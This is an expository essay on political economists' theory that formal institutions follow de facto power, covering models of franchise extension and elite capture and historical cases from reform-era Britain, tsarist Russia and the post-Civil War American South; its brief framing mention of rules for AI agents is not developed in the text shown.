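# De facto and de jure power: why institutions follow the distribution of power, and what that implies for rules governing AI agents

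## De jure and de facto power, and the claim that rules follow power

De jure power is power that formal rules give to a person or group, such as a vote, an office or a legal right. De facto power is power that a group has regardless of the rules, because it has money or weapons, does work that others cannot do without, or can organise. Political economists use this distinction to explain why some laws and constitutions last while others are ignored. The best-known version of this explanation comes from Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In outline, they argue that formal rules last while groups with de facto power support them, and that a group that gains such power tries to rewrite the rules in its own favour.

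The theory rests on the fact that whoever enforces a rule is stronger than whoever has to obey it. A parking fine works because the city can tow the car, a contract because a court can seize the debtor's assets, and a ban on a product because inspectors can close the shop. Historians have long asked what happens to a rule if the party it governs becomes the stronger one, as with kings and barons. The same question now arises for AI agents (AI systems that pursue tasks over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems), since people are writing rules for them while the agents are still weak.

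In this literature, an institution is a rule together with whatever makes people follow it. The economic historian Douglass North defined institutions as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction", and Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) start from his definition in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*. Political institutions, such as an election law or a requirement that the king ask parliament before he raises a tax, allocate authority. Economic institutions govern property, labour and trade. In *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, a paper based on his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu (2025) counts the way officials interpret and apply a law as part of the institution. On that view, a speed limit with cameras is a different institution from the same limit without them.

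In Chile in 1973, President Salvador Allende held de jure power, since the constitution entitled him to propose laws and issue decrees. The army had no such entitlement, but its weapons gave it de facto power. Under General Augusto Pinochet, it removed Allende and reversed his land reform and nationalisation of industry. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2004), in *Institutions as the Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, the working-paper version of the 2005 chapter, use the coup to argue that actual political power is always the joint outcome of de jure and de facto power. Groups without an army can also have de facto power, through strikes, riots or costly but peaceful protest. Acemoglu (2026), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, calls the resulting limit on rulers a revolution constraint. An elite is a small group with a large share of de facto power and an interest in keeping the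 rules that favour it. Even an elite that fills every office may still have to leave the citizens enough to keep them from revolting.

Numbers alone do not give a group this kind of power. Suppose twenty households share a private road full of potholes. All would benefit from repairs, but each would benefit just as much if the other nineteen paid, so the potholes stay. This is the collective action problem, the difficulty of getting members of a group to contribute to something that benefits all of them, including those who contribute nothing. The temptation to leave the work to others is stronger for rebels, because a peasant who stays home avoids the risk of being hanged and still gets lower rent if the revolt succeeds. Medieval peasants sometimes revolted anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that they have no satisfactory theory of when groups overcome this problem, and they build their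 framework mainly on the other source of de facto power, economic resources. This gap matters because coups and revolutions happen when a group does overcome it.

A commitment problem arises when a promise fails because the person who makes it will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Suppose a teenager offers to mow the lawn on Sunday if his father pays him on Friday. Once he has the money, he has less reason to do the work. Businesses get around this problem with contracts, which courts enforce with the backing of the state, but no higher authority enforces the state's own promises. A dictator who promises to govern by democratic rules but keeps his army remains the final judge of whether he has kept his word. If citizens instead offer him a pension for stepping down, he can't make them pay it once he has given up power.

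### The cycle of institutions and resources

Acemoglu and colleagues join these pieces into a cycle that runs from one period, t, to the next, t+1:

1. Political institutions at t determine who has de jure power at t.
2. The distribution of resources at t (land, capital, skills) determines who has de facto power at t.
3. De jure and de facto power together determine the economic institutions at t.
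4. The same combined power determines the political institutions at t+1.
5. The economic institutions at t determine how well the economy performs at t, and who owns what at t+1.

Political institutions and the distribution of resources carry over from each period to the next. In the model, anyone who knows both at time t can work out everything else. Step 4 involves a lag, because a group that grows rich in this period still faces this period's constitution and can at most change the next one.

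The paper's example is medieval Europe, where political institutions gave kings nearly all the de jure power. Kings used it to seize goods, default on their debts and hand out privileges to allies, so merchants and landowners had little reason to invest. A large share of the wealth stayed with the crown, and the next period began with much the same distribution of wealth and power.

The cycle tends to reproduce itself for two reasons. People who owe their power to the existing political institutions generally want to keep them, and a group that is already rich can use its wealth to obtain rules that keep it rich. An economist will object that this leaves money on the table. If better rules would enlarge the whole economy, the elite could allow them and take a cut. Acemoglu answers with a small model. Let S be the elite's yearly payoff under the status quo, K its payoff if it reforms and keeps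 power, and L its payoff if it reforms and loses power, with K > S > L. In the first year after a reform the elite collects K. From then on it has lost power for good with probability p, and otherwise keeps it for good. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the elite puts on next year relative to this year, the two choices are worth:

- refuse the reform: S / (1 − δ)
- allow the reform: K + δ[(1 − p)K + pL] / (1 − δ)

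The elite does better by refusing the reform whenever δ > (K − S) / (p(K − L)). With invented values of S = 5, K = 8, L = 2 and a 60 per cent chance of losing power, the threshold is about 0.83. An elite that weights next year at 0.9 blocks the reform, and one that weights it at 0.7 accepts it. Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it makes the elite more resistant to reform, because a patient elite cares more about the years after its fall. A more secure elite is more willing to reform. If the risk of losing power falls to 30 per cent, the threshold rises above 1 and even the most patient elite accepts. Acemoglu also concludes that elites may be readier to reform when their hold on power is safe.

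Tsarist Russia fits the model fairly well. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the government of Nicholas I (1825–1855) built almost no railways because it feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that trains would let them move around. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, started a large railway programme, brought in a western legal system and freed the serfs.

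In this theory, a defeat of this kind is a shock, meaning a change in technology or in the international environment that comes from outside the cycle and upsets the balance of de facto power. New values enter at step 2, and the old political institutions no longer match the new distribution of strength. Russia is a slightly awkward example because the same dynasty ruled before and after the war. The change seems to have been in what the tsar wanted. Robinson (2008), in *How Institutions Change Over Time*, allows for this, since he expects institutions to change after a sufficiently large shift either in the distribution of power or in the interests of those who hold it. He admits that few generalisations are available about how large the shift must be, which makes the theory better at explaining a change afterwards than at predicting one.

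### Harrington, Marx and Lassalle

The idea that rules follow power is much older than economists' work on it. James Harrington's *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656) already used the terms de jure and de facto, but de jure meant government by laws and de facto meant government by a few men in their private interest. Harrington thought that who governs depends on who owns the land. If one man owns about three quarters of it, the country is an absolute monarchy. If a nobility does, it is a mixed monarchy, and if ownership is so widely spread that no small group outweighs the rest, it is a commonwealth. He thought a ruler could defy this balance by force, but did not expect such a ruler to last.

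Thomas Hobbes had argued a few years earlier that agreements are mere words unless force backs them. Harrington added that force depends on being able to feed soldiers, because an army "is a beast that has a great belly". A king who feeds his army from his own land can ignore agreements, but he has to keep his word to the nobles if his soldiers live off their estates. Harrington also saw that rules affect resources in turn, which is step 5 of the modern cycle. Laws that restrict who may hold land preserve the balance, and with it the government. He thought the English monarchy began to weaken when a statute let the nobility sell their estates.

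Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), widened the foundation from land to the whole organisation of production. In his account, a legal and political superstructure rises on this foundation, which later writers call the economic base. As productive forces develop, they come into conflict with existing property law, and the change in the base transforms the superstructure "sooner or later", which leaves the timing open. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism*, criticise Marx for neglecting institutions and the way technology itself evolves. In their cycle, political rules are a cause as well as a result.

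The German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle put the claim bluntly in *On the Essence of Constitutions*, a lecture he gave in Berlin in April 1862. He asked his audience to imagine that fire had destroyed every copy of Prussia's laws, and argued that the citizens still could not write whatever new ones they liked. If they left out the king, he would reply that the army still obeyed him. If anyone tried to bring back the medieval guilds, the great industrialists could shut their factories and send hungry workers into the streets. The bankers could refuse the government loans. Lassalle concluded that each of these groups is part of the real constitution, by which he meant the actual relation of forces in the country. He considered the written constitution a scrap of paper that gives way when the two conflict.

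Lassalle was thinking of the recent revolution in Prussia. In March 1848 a rising in Berlin forced the king's troops to retreat, and a National Assembly began drafting a constitution. The Assembly left the army under royal command. By November the government had sent the Assembly home and disarmed the citizens, and in December the king issued a fairly liberal constitution of his own, which he began to cut back within months. A new electoral law of 1849 sorted voters into three classes by the tax they paid, and gave the 153,808 richest the same political weight as the 2,691,950 in the bottom class. Lassalle's explanation for the defeat is close to the collective action problem. He argued that the nation was far stronger than the army but rarely united, while the army was organised, had cannon and could act at any time.

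For Lassalle, the stronger force gets its way and the written constitution records the result. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the groups bargain, and each would often gain from a deal, but the side that will be stronger later cannot commit now to keeping its promises. Written rules matter more in this theory than they do for Lassalle because they determine who will hold de jure power later. A group may therefore care more about a change in the constitution than about any promise of good policy.

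### Backing and shifts

Writers on this subject often merge the claim that a rule persists only while people with power support it with the claim that every shift of power changes the rules. Lassalle asserted both, saying that a written constitution is stable only when it expresses the real relation of forces, and that any constitution which departs from that relation is bound to fall. A century later, the constitutional lawyer Konrad Hesse objected in *Die normative Kraft der Verfassung* ("The Normative Force of the Constitution", 1959) that a perfect match between law and political reality is only a hypothetical limiting case. If facts prevailed over law whenever the two differed, the legal constitution would be overridden every day, and no constitutional law would remain.

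Hesse's argument weakens the claim about shifts but mostly not the claim about backing. A rule can outlive the group that wrote it if the group now in power also finds it useful, cannot organise, or would lose more by changing it than it would gain. In the cycle, political institutions change only after a large enough shift in power. Some shifts also cancel out. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models an elite that loses de jure power and offsets the loss by spending on de facto power.

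Rules and power have not always changed together in Latin America. Robinson counts fifteen constitutions in the Dominican Republic between 1844 and 1896, and finds that such formal changes across the region often left the underlying economic pattern in place. In Bolivia, the 1952 revolution removed the old ruling elite, but Robinson judges that it did little for the country's institutions or growth because the new rulers faced much the same incentives as the old. The revolution did abolish the last compulsory labour service left over from colonial times, so a specific rule changed even though the broader pattern did not. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020), in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, take a middle position, that most institutions are constantly changing but earlier choices shape the path they take.

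If every shift of power changes the rules, writing rules for a party that may grow stronger is wasted work. But if rules only need the backing of powerful groups, they can hold for as long as enough of those groups still want them.

The claim about backing can become circular, because if a rule survives, one can always say that somebody powerful must have wanted it. To test the claim, a historian has to measure power before looking at what became of the rule, and then search for cases in which a group had the means and the desire to break a rule but kept obeying it. Lassalle's version would be hard to test this way, since he counted public opinion and general culture among the forces that make up the real constitution, and almost any outcome fits a list that long. Acemoglu and Robinson list only wealth, weapons and the ability to solve the collective action problem. A historian can measure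 wealth and weapons in advance, but can usually see a group's ability to organise only after it has organised.

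## Why groups turn temporary strength into permanent rules

The ability to organise is hard to measure in advance, partly because it comes and goes. A bad harvest or a lost war can fill a capital's streets with protesters, most of whom are back at work a few months later. Acemoglu and Robinson built their best-known model around such moments to explain why the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer people, who were then likely to tax them.

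Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that rulers extended the vote because they feared a revolution and had no less damaging way to prevent one. Citizens can only occasionally threaten revolt. While the threat lasts, rulers will promise to tax themselves more and give money to the poor, but the commitment problem means that citizens have little reason to trust those promises once the threat passes. Extending the vote avoids this problem because citizens can then set taxes themselves, even when they can't threaten revolt.

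In the model, each period begins with everyone learning whether the poor can revolt. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote and, if it does not, how much to transfer to the poor. The poor then revolt or stay at home. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth, and the elite loses everything. Acemoglu and Robinson remove the collective action problem by assuming that rebels can exclude anyone who stayed at home from the spoils. They also assume that nobody can take the vote back once citizens have it, though their 2001 paper, *A Theory of Political Transitions*, allows for coups.

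### A worked example

Suppose a successful revolt would make citizens better off by 4 in every period, after counting the damage. Rulers can transfer at most 10 in any one period, because above a certain tax rate people move their work to where the tax collector can't find it. Citizens value the next period at 0.9 of the present one (the discount factor), and a threat arises in each period with probability q. If rulers pay only under threat, citizens who could revolt today get 10 now and an average of 10q in each later period. Spread evenly over time, this is worth

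10 × (1 − 0.9 × (1 − q))

per period. It prevents a revolt when it comes to at least 4, so q must be at least one third.

At q = 0.5, the largest possible transfers are worth 5.5, and the rulers can keep power. Paying about 7.3 in each dangerous period, rather than the full 10, is enough. At q = 0.1, the largest possible transfers are worth only 1.9, and citizens would rather revolt. The rulers then have to share power or repress. If they share it, the citizens vote themselves 10 in every period, which is worth more to them than a revolt.

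In the model, citizens who rarely get the chance to threaten revolt need to change who decides while they still can, whereas citizens who can threaten it all the time can rely on transfers, because they can demand them again next year. This is odd, because one would expect the better organised group to win the constitutional change. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the vote. The comparison needs some care, since all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled much of the rural vote and parliament could not appoint ministers.

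Inequality makes transfers less likely to work, because the poor gain more by seizing the wealth of the rich. If a revolt is worth 6 instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 0.56, so transfers no longer suffice at q = 0.5.

The threshold is not sharp. Suppose q = 0.1 and citizens are sure they will get the vote the next time they threaten revolt. A payment of 10 now, with the vote to follow, is then worth about 5.7 a period to them. They would accept it, so the rulers would like to put off reform. But if citizens expect the rulers to put it off every time, they revolt. The outcome is therefore left to chance, with rulers sometimes conceding and citizens sometimes revolting. The rulers have to concede at once only when q falls below about 0.05. Acemoglu and Robinson later published *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). The original paper's appendix also shows that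 rulers can sometimes keep power when q is below the threshold by paying in quiet periods too, if they know they would lose power at the next threat if they stopped.

The 2000 paper leaves out repression. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, elites may have to create democracy when repression costs too much and citizens don't believe their promises. The cost of repression matters most when threats are rare, because a ruler who faces a revolt in one period out of ten has to pay for repression only in that period. In the example, if repression always works, rulers prefer it to democracy at q = 0.1 as long as each round costs them less than about 53. At q = 0.5, where they can use transfers instead, they prefer repression only if each round costs less than about 7. So although citizens can't rely on promises when threats are rare, the model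 predicts reform only if force is very expensive or likely to fail.

Rulers can also hand over assets that are hard to take back, such as land. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, both under pressure from the communist victory in China. Neither became a democracy until much later. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the delay by arguing that an early transfer let the poor build up wealth, which kept inequality down and made later unrest easier to buy off.

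### The Swing riots and the Reform Act of 1832

The evidence in the 2000 paper is mostly British. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest, and redistribution followed. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927, although there was also a world war in that period. The share of ten-year-olds at school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first reform, as saying he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". In *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, Osborne (2024) argues that they misinterpret Grey and make errors in presenting the evidence.

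The Swing riots allow a test that does not depend on what politicians said. In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began a wave of arson and machine-breaking that spread across southern England and peaked in November. They sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary Captain Swing. The worst violence came between two general elections, and the second, in the spring of 1831, was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform. The Whigs and the few Radicals supported the reform bill, and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

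Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that reformers won in 1831, controlling for each constituency's earlier support for the Whigs and for reform. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. On this estimate, the riots raised the average share from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 48.1 per cent, while the reformers actually won 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the increase to the riots, but on these figures it is closer to two fifths.

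Aidt and Franck checked whether the riots had happened in places that were turning towards reform anyway. They tested whether the riots were associated with the results of the 1830 election, held before the violence peaked, and found that they were not. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect on the 1831 vote either. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, they also used walking time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that probably had little to do with local opinion about parliament. These estimates, and others that compared similar constituencies, were two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole swing.

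This is good evidence that fear of violence influenced voters, but it doesn't fit the model very closely. The rioters were landless labourers, and the Reform Act did not give them the vote. It enlarged the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent, mostly by admitting people with some property. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. That would weaken a future revolt, whereas in the model the elite gives the vote to the people who threaten it.

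Members of parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. They found that violence in towns, but not in the countryside, had some influence on how members voted. Peaceful agitation was also important, and some members supported the bill because they expected to gain from it.

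### Peasant unrest and seats in Russia

Many theories predict reform after unrest, and rulers under pressure also redistribute and repress more. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory differs in predicting that a group that rarely poses a threat will get more power than one that often does. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested this prediction on Russia under Alexander II.

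In 1864, three years after freeing the serfs, the tsar's government created the zemstvo, an elected local assembly that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. The founding law fixed how many seats peasants would hold in each district. Their share ranged from 15 to 69 per cent and averaged 41. Castañeda Dower and colleagues compared the peasants' share in 365 districts with how often peasants had rebelled there, measured by the proportion of years from 1851 to 1863 in which surviving records show disturbances. Peasants got a smaller share of the seats in districts where they had rebelled more often.

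In the raw data, the peasants' share was only about one percentage point lower in districts at the 75th percentile of unrest than in districts at the 25th. But the records miss many disturbances, and such errors tend to hide a real effect. Castañeda Dower and colleagues therefore used the share of serfs in each district to predict its unrest. Serfs rebelled more than other peasants, and where they lived depended largely on which land earlier rulers had granted to nobles. With this correction, the same increase in unrest lowers the peasants' share from 48.3 to 38.5 per cent.

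The larger figure depends on the assumption that serfdom affected seats only through unrest. That assumption would fail if, for example, officials withheld seats from former serfs because they thought them unfit to govern. Controlling for the number of rural schools, a rough measure of peasants' readiness for office, barely changes the result. A separate estimate based on religious divisions is similar in size but less precise.

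The pattern matches the prediction, but officials may have just kept seats away from people they feared. They gave the landed gentry in turbulent Solikamsk, in Perm province, more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them, while letting peasants dominate the assemblies in two peaceful districts of Kazan province.

Castañeda Dower and colleagues tested a prediction that could separate these explanations. If seats served as a commitment to future spending, rulers should have relied on spending itself where they granted no seats. Frequent unrest should then have led to more new schools in districts without a zemstvo than in districts with one. Using school counts from 1860 and 1880, the researchers found the opposite. The link between unrest and school-building was more negative in districts without a zemstvo. They conclude that no existing model explains both results.

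This doesn't refute the commitment theory. Schools were only one way of spending money on peasants, and many of the districts without assemblies were in border regions where the government may have had other reasons to hold back. The reform also didn't transfer much power, since peasants held an absolute majority in only eight districts. Still, the best evidence that frequent threats lead to less representation comes from a case where Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for this pattern seems to fail.

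### Other explanations of the vote

Some elites may want a larger electorate because they would benefit from it. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that extending the vote shifts politicians from patronage to public goods. Suppose a minister has 1,000 to spend. With 10 voters, he can win each of them with a favour worth 100. With 10,000 voters, he has only 0.1 for each, so he does better to build a sewer that everyone can use. Members of the elite who want sewers may therefore vote for reform even if nobody is protesting.

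Politicians may also extend the vote in the hope that grateful new voters will support them. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a bill that extended the vote further than the Liberal bill he had helped to defeat the year before. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was looking for votes. His act raised the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but only 45 per cent in the counties, where Conservatives were strongest, and his party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable and fought over its terms. That seems plausible for 1867, but a politician can extend the vote for party advantage and misjudge the result.

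In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that rising groups that fear expropriation by the state are the main force behind democratization. Manufacturers who grow rich under an autocrat have more each year that he could seize, so they want a parliament that can restrain him. Acemoglu and Robinson instead emphasise the elite's fear of the poor. Britain's 1832 Reform Act fits Ansell and Samuels's account fairly well, since it gave votes to householders with property worth at least ten pounds a year and seats to the industrial cities. Acemoglu and Robinson had already rejected a related theory, in which the middle class brings in the poor as allies. They pointed out that few middle-class politicians in Britain wanted workers to vote, and quoted Lord Elcho's warning that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". That argument is stronger for 1867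 than for 1832, when hardly any workers stood to gain the vote.

How often does each explanation fit? Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined 78 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008 and found that about half took place amid conflict over the distribution of wealth. They did not check whether elites gave way in order to make future redistribution credible. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, who reports their count, went through 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015 and did check. He wrote a history of each episode, compared it with five theories in which rulers choose democracy on purpose, and graded how well each theory fitted. He repeated the exercise under eight definitions of democratisation and averaged the results:

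| Explanation | Share of cases in which it probably or very probably fits |
|---|---|
| Commitment to redistribute, to prevent revolution | 5% |
| Winning new voters for the ruling party | 5% |
| Motivating citizens to fight in a war | 5% |
| Moving governments away from patronage | 2% |
| Compromise after a long, inconclusive struggle | 16% |
| At least one of these five | 29% |
| At least one significant mistake by the rulers | 74% |

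The shares overlap, because rulers can blunder into a crisis and then choose reform as a way out. The commitment theory's share is low even though popular mobilisation preceded at least three quarters of the transitions. In many cases the protesters had other grievances, such as a rigged election, or the new government never redistributed much. Treisman judges that only South Africa in 1994 "very probably" fits the theory. He counts Britain's 1884 reform as a probable case, but also as a probable bid for votes by the Liberals.

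Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that gave the ruler a worse expected result than another feasible choice, even if it looked sensible at the time. Before the Paris revolution of February 1848, King Louis-Philippe refused to add even fifty thousand voters to the electorate because he would have lost his majority, and he then lost his throne in the revolution. The Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet called a referendum on his own rule because he was sure he would win, and was furious when he lost.

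It is easy to find mistakes in the record of someone who lost power, so Treisman had a second researcher code 14 of the cases from the same sources without seeing his verdicts. The second researcher also blamed mistakes in 12 of them. A harder problem is that Treisman looked only at episodes in which democracy arrived. His data leave out autocrats who made the same errors and survived, so we can't tell from the 74 per cent how much a mistake raises the chance of democracy. Treisman makes no general causal claim, and he accepts that deeper conditions may make revolution likelier and shape what follows. Louis-Philippe's stubbornness, for example, brought him down because Parisians were able to overthrow him.

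Mistakes are hard to reconcile with the bargain at the centre of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which rulers recognise a threat when it comes and make the concession that leaves them best off. In up to 49 per cent of Treisman's cases, the old rulers had already fallen and their successors brought in the reforms. The model does not cover these cases, because its revolutions do not lead to democracy. They fit the broader claim that groups which gain de facto power rewrite the rules, but that claim does not explain why the winners chose to share power rather than keep it.

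## How an elite can cancel a change in the rules

In the franchise model, citizens who win the vote can set taxes as they like. But a landowner who loses control of parliament still has his land, and he can spend part of the income from it on bribes, party funds or armed men. Acemoglu and Robinson built a later model around this response in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (circulated in 2006, published in 2008). They wanted to explain why Latin America's many new constitutions had done so little for farm workers.

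### Why landowners spend more under democracy

The country in the model has an elite of M landowners and a very large number of workers. Each year, every landowner decides how much to spend on influence or force. If each spends θ, and a unit of spending buys φ units of power, the elite's power is φMθ. The workers are too numerous to organise on purpose, so their power is a random number, ω, which is high in a year of strikes and low in a quiet one. Democracy adds a fixed amount, η, to the workers' power because they can then vote and political parties help them act together.

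Landowners have to spend before they learn ω. The stronger side then decides whether landowners may hold wages below the market level this year, and whether the country will be a democracy next year. The landowners win if:

- without democracy: φMθ(N) ≥ ω
- with democracy: φMθ(D) ≥ ω + η

A landowner goes on spending until one more unit costs him as much as it brings in. Let f be the amount that one more unit of power adds to the elite's chance of winning, and W what winning is worth to him. He stops when φ × f × W = 1. W consists of the extra profit from low wages this year and the advantage of starting next year without democracy, and it is the same in both regimes. So is φ. He must therefore stop at the same f in both regimes. Near that point, each further unit of power adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, so f can be the same only if the elite's power minus the citizens'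 fixed advantage is also the same:

φMθ(D) − η = φMθ(N), which gives θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM)

Suppose there are 10 landowners, with φ = 2, η = 4 and θ(N) = 0.5. Without democracy, the elite's power is 10, and it loses only if ω is above 10. Suppose also that this happens one year in five, that winning is worth 25 to each landowner, and that one more unit of power would raise the chance of winning by 2 percentage points. If a landowner spent one more unit, the expected gain would be 2 × 0.02 × 25 = 1, which only equals the extra spending, so no landowner wants to spend more.

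Now the country becomes a democracy. If the landowners went on spending 0.5 each, they would lose whenever ω was above 6, which might be three years in ten. But an extra unit of power would now add about 3 percentage points to their chances of winning, so an extra unit of spending would bring in 1.5. They therefore raise their spending until each pays 0.5 + 4/20 = 0.7. The elite's power is then 14, and the increase of 4 cancels η, so workers again win only when ω is above 10. Workers can now vote, but they get market wages exactly as often as before. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The only lasting effect of democracy is that each landowner pays 0.2 more a year for the same chance of winning.

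A somewhat larger η, the advantage democracy gives workers, is bad for them. A landowner who loses this year has to spend an extra η/(φM) next year, so a larger η makes him fight harder to prevent democracy. A larger elite is weaker because its collective action problem is worse.

The elite can fully cancel the effect of democracy only under several assumptions. Landowners must be few enough that each sees that his own money makes a difference, and workers must be unable to respond by raising money themselves, as a trade union would. A unit of spending must buy as much power under democracy as without it, and democracy must leave landowners with the same land and the same profit from low wages. The result also depends on the model's simple assumptions that democracy adds a fixed amount to the workers' power and that the elite's power rises in proportion to its spending. Acemoglu and Robinson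 accept that full cancellation is a special case, and expect that the elite will more often offset only part of its loss.

### Regime changes, captured democracy and permanent democracy

If a democratic government bans private militias, and this halves what the landowners' money can buy under democracy, then with the numbers above the landowners would lose about 34 per cent of the time under democracy and 17 per cent under dictatorship. These figures assume that ω follows an exponential distribution and that landowners value next year at 0.9 of this one. The country still moves back and forth between regimes, but its history now matters, because a democracy is twice as likely as a dictatorship to be democratic the following year. Landowners also do slightly better under dictatorship than before, because they have more to fear from democracy and spend more to prevent it. A similar pattern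 appears if landowners who regain power need time to undo the workers' gains.

In another version, overthrowing a democracy takes more power than controlling its labour rules. Suppose the elite's power is 14 and it needs a lead of at least 3 over the citizens to end democracy. If the citizens' power is 15, they win and wages are set freely. If it is 9, the elite holds down wages and abolishes elections. If it is 12, the elite gets its labour rules but elections continue. This last case is a captured democracy, in which democracy survives but economic rules still favour the old elite.

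Low wages can even be more common in this kind of democracy than in a dictatorship. Under democracy, extra spending may win the elite both its labour rules and a change of regime, whereas a dictatorship is already fairly safe, so extra spending does less to protect it. In this version, workers support democracy only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they value it for other reasons.

Democracy can also become permanent if η is large enough. Acemoglu and Robinson's condition is that citizens have more power than an elite that spends nothing, even in the citizens' weakest year. If each landowner then expects the others to spend nothing, a small contribution of his own gives the elite no chance of winning, so nobody spends and democracy lasts. If landowners expect one another to spend, however, the elite may still compete for power. The condition also covers only small contributions,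 and a landowner with enough at stake might find a very large one worthwhile.

Modest political reforms may therefore achieve little by themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson expect more from reforms that also limit what the elite's money can buy or reduce the elite's profit from low wages. In the model, landowners must pay workers at least what they could earn by farming or making things on their own, so that profit falls when this outside option improves.

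### The American South

The main historical example is the South after the Civil War. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865, and by 1870 Black men had a constitutional right to vote. Legally, the planters had lost both their workforce and their monopoly on politics.

The planters kept their land, however. President Andrew Johnson blocked proposals to give freed families forty acres each, and the congressman George Washington Julian asked what use abolition would be "if the old agricultural basis of aristocratic power shall remain". Planters tried to bring back gang labour, in which overseers had driven teams of slaves through the fields, but freed people refused to sign the contracts. Alabama then passed a Black Code that punished vagrancy and forbade employers to lure away each other's workers. The Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep Black workers in the plantation districts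 and make them work.

For about a decade, Republican politicians supported by Black voters and the Union army competed for power in the South. In 1877, President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops as part of a bargain with Southern politicians. Southern Democrats then built a one-party system, using poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from Black men and many poor white men. They also passed the segregation laws known as Jim Crow. By 1900, all but two states outside the South required children to attend school, while in the South only Kentucky did. Educated workers would have found it easier to leave. Income per head in the South fell from about 70 per cent of the national average before the war to about half, and stayed there until the 1940s.

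*De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, a short companion paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, attributes the end of this system to several changes that together reduced the planters' profit from cheap labour and their ability to control politics. Black workers moved north in large numbers from the 1940s. By the end of the 1950s, machines picked half the crop in the main cotton states, so planters needed fewer workers. The civil rights movement organised boycotts and sit-ins, and the federal government intervened with the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

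The 1870s fit the model best, because Black men could vote and planters used intimidation to offset their votes. In the later disenfranchisement, planters were taking back de jure power itself, which looks more like a change of regime than a captured democracy. Alabama's Black Code came before Black suffrage, so it was a response to the loss of slavery rather than of political control.

The model also leaves out outside powers such as the Union army. Black suffrage in the South depended partly on federal troops, and the North later lost interest in keeping them there. On this reading, planters had to match the full strength of the new rules only until the troops left, and then faced voters who had much less protection. This fits the claim that rules need powerful backers at least as well as it fits the claim about elite spending.

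### What became of slaveholding families

Showing that planters fully offset the change in the rules would require evidence that they got the labour rules they wanted as often after the Civil War as before it. Historians and economists have instead measured whether the same families stayed rich. The historian Jonathan Wiener followed the largest landowning families in five counties of western Alabama and found that 101 of 236 were still in the local elite in 1870. In the decade before the war, 110 of 236 had kept their place, so the war seems to have made little difference to turnover.

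Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, studied the whole South. Emancipation wiped out all of slaveholders' wealth in slaves, but not their land or buildings, so they compared white families that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. They used census records to follow fathers to 1870, sons to 1900 and grandsons to 1940.

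Ager and colleagues report in a 2019 working paper that between 1860 and 1870, wealth fell by 38 per cent for the median white household in the South and by 75 per cent for a household at the 90th percentile. Among families that had been equally rich, those who had owned 18 or more slaves had about 20 per cent less wealth in 1870 than those who had owned one. In the published version, Ager and colleagues report that sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and grandsons had caught up completely by 1940. If children's wealth depended mainly on what their parents could give them, about half of such a gap should have remained in the next generation.

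Ager and colleagues think that social connections helped slaveholders' sons recover. The sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, particularly ones that had lost less in the war, and these ties may have given them access to capital and jobs. Skill at running plantations is a less likely explanation, because the researchers found recovery in towns as well as in cotton country. However, the 1900 census did not record wealth, so they had to estimate it from each man's occupation and where he lived.

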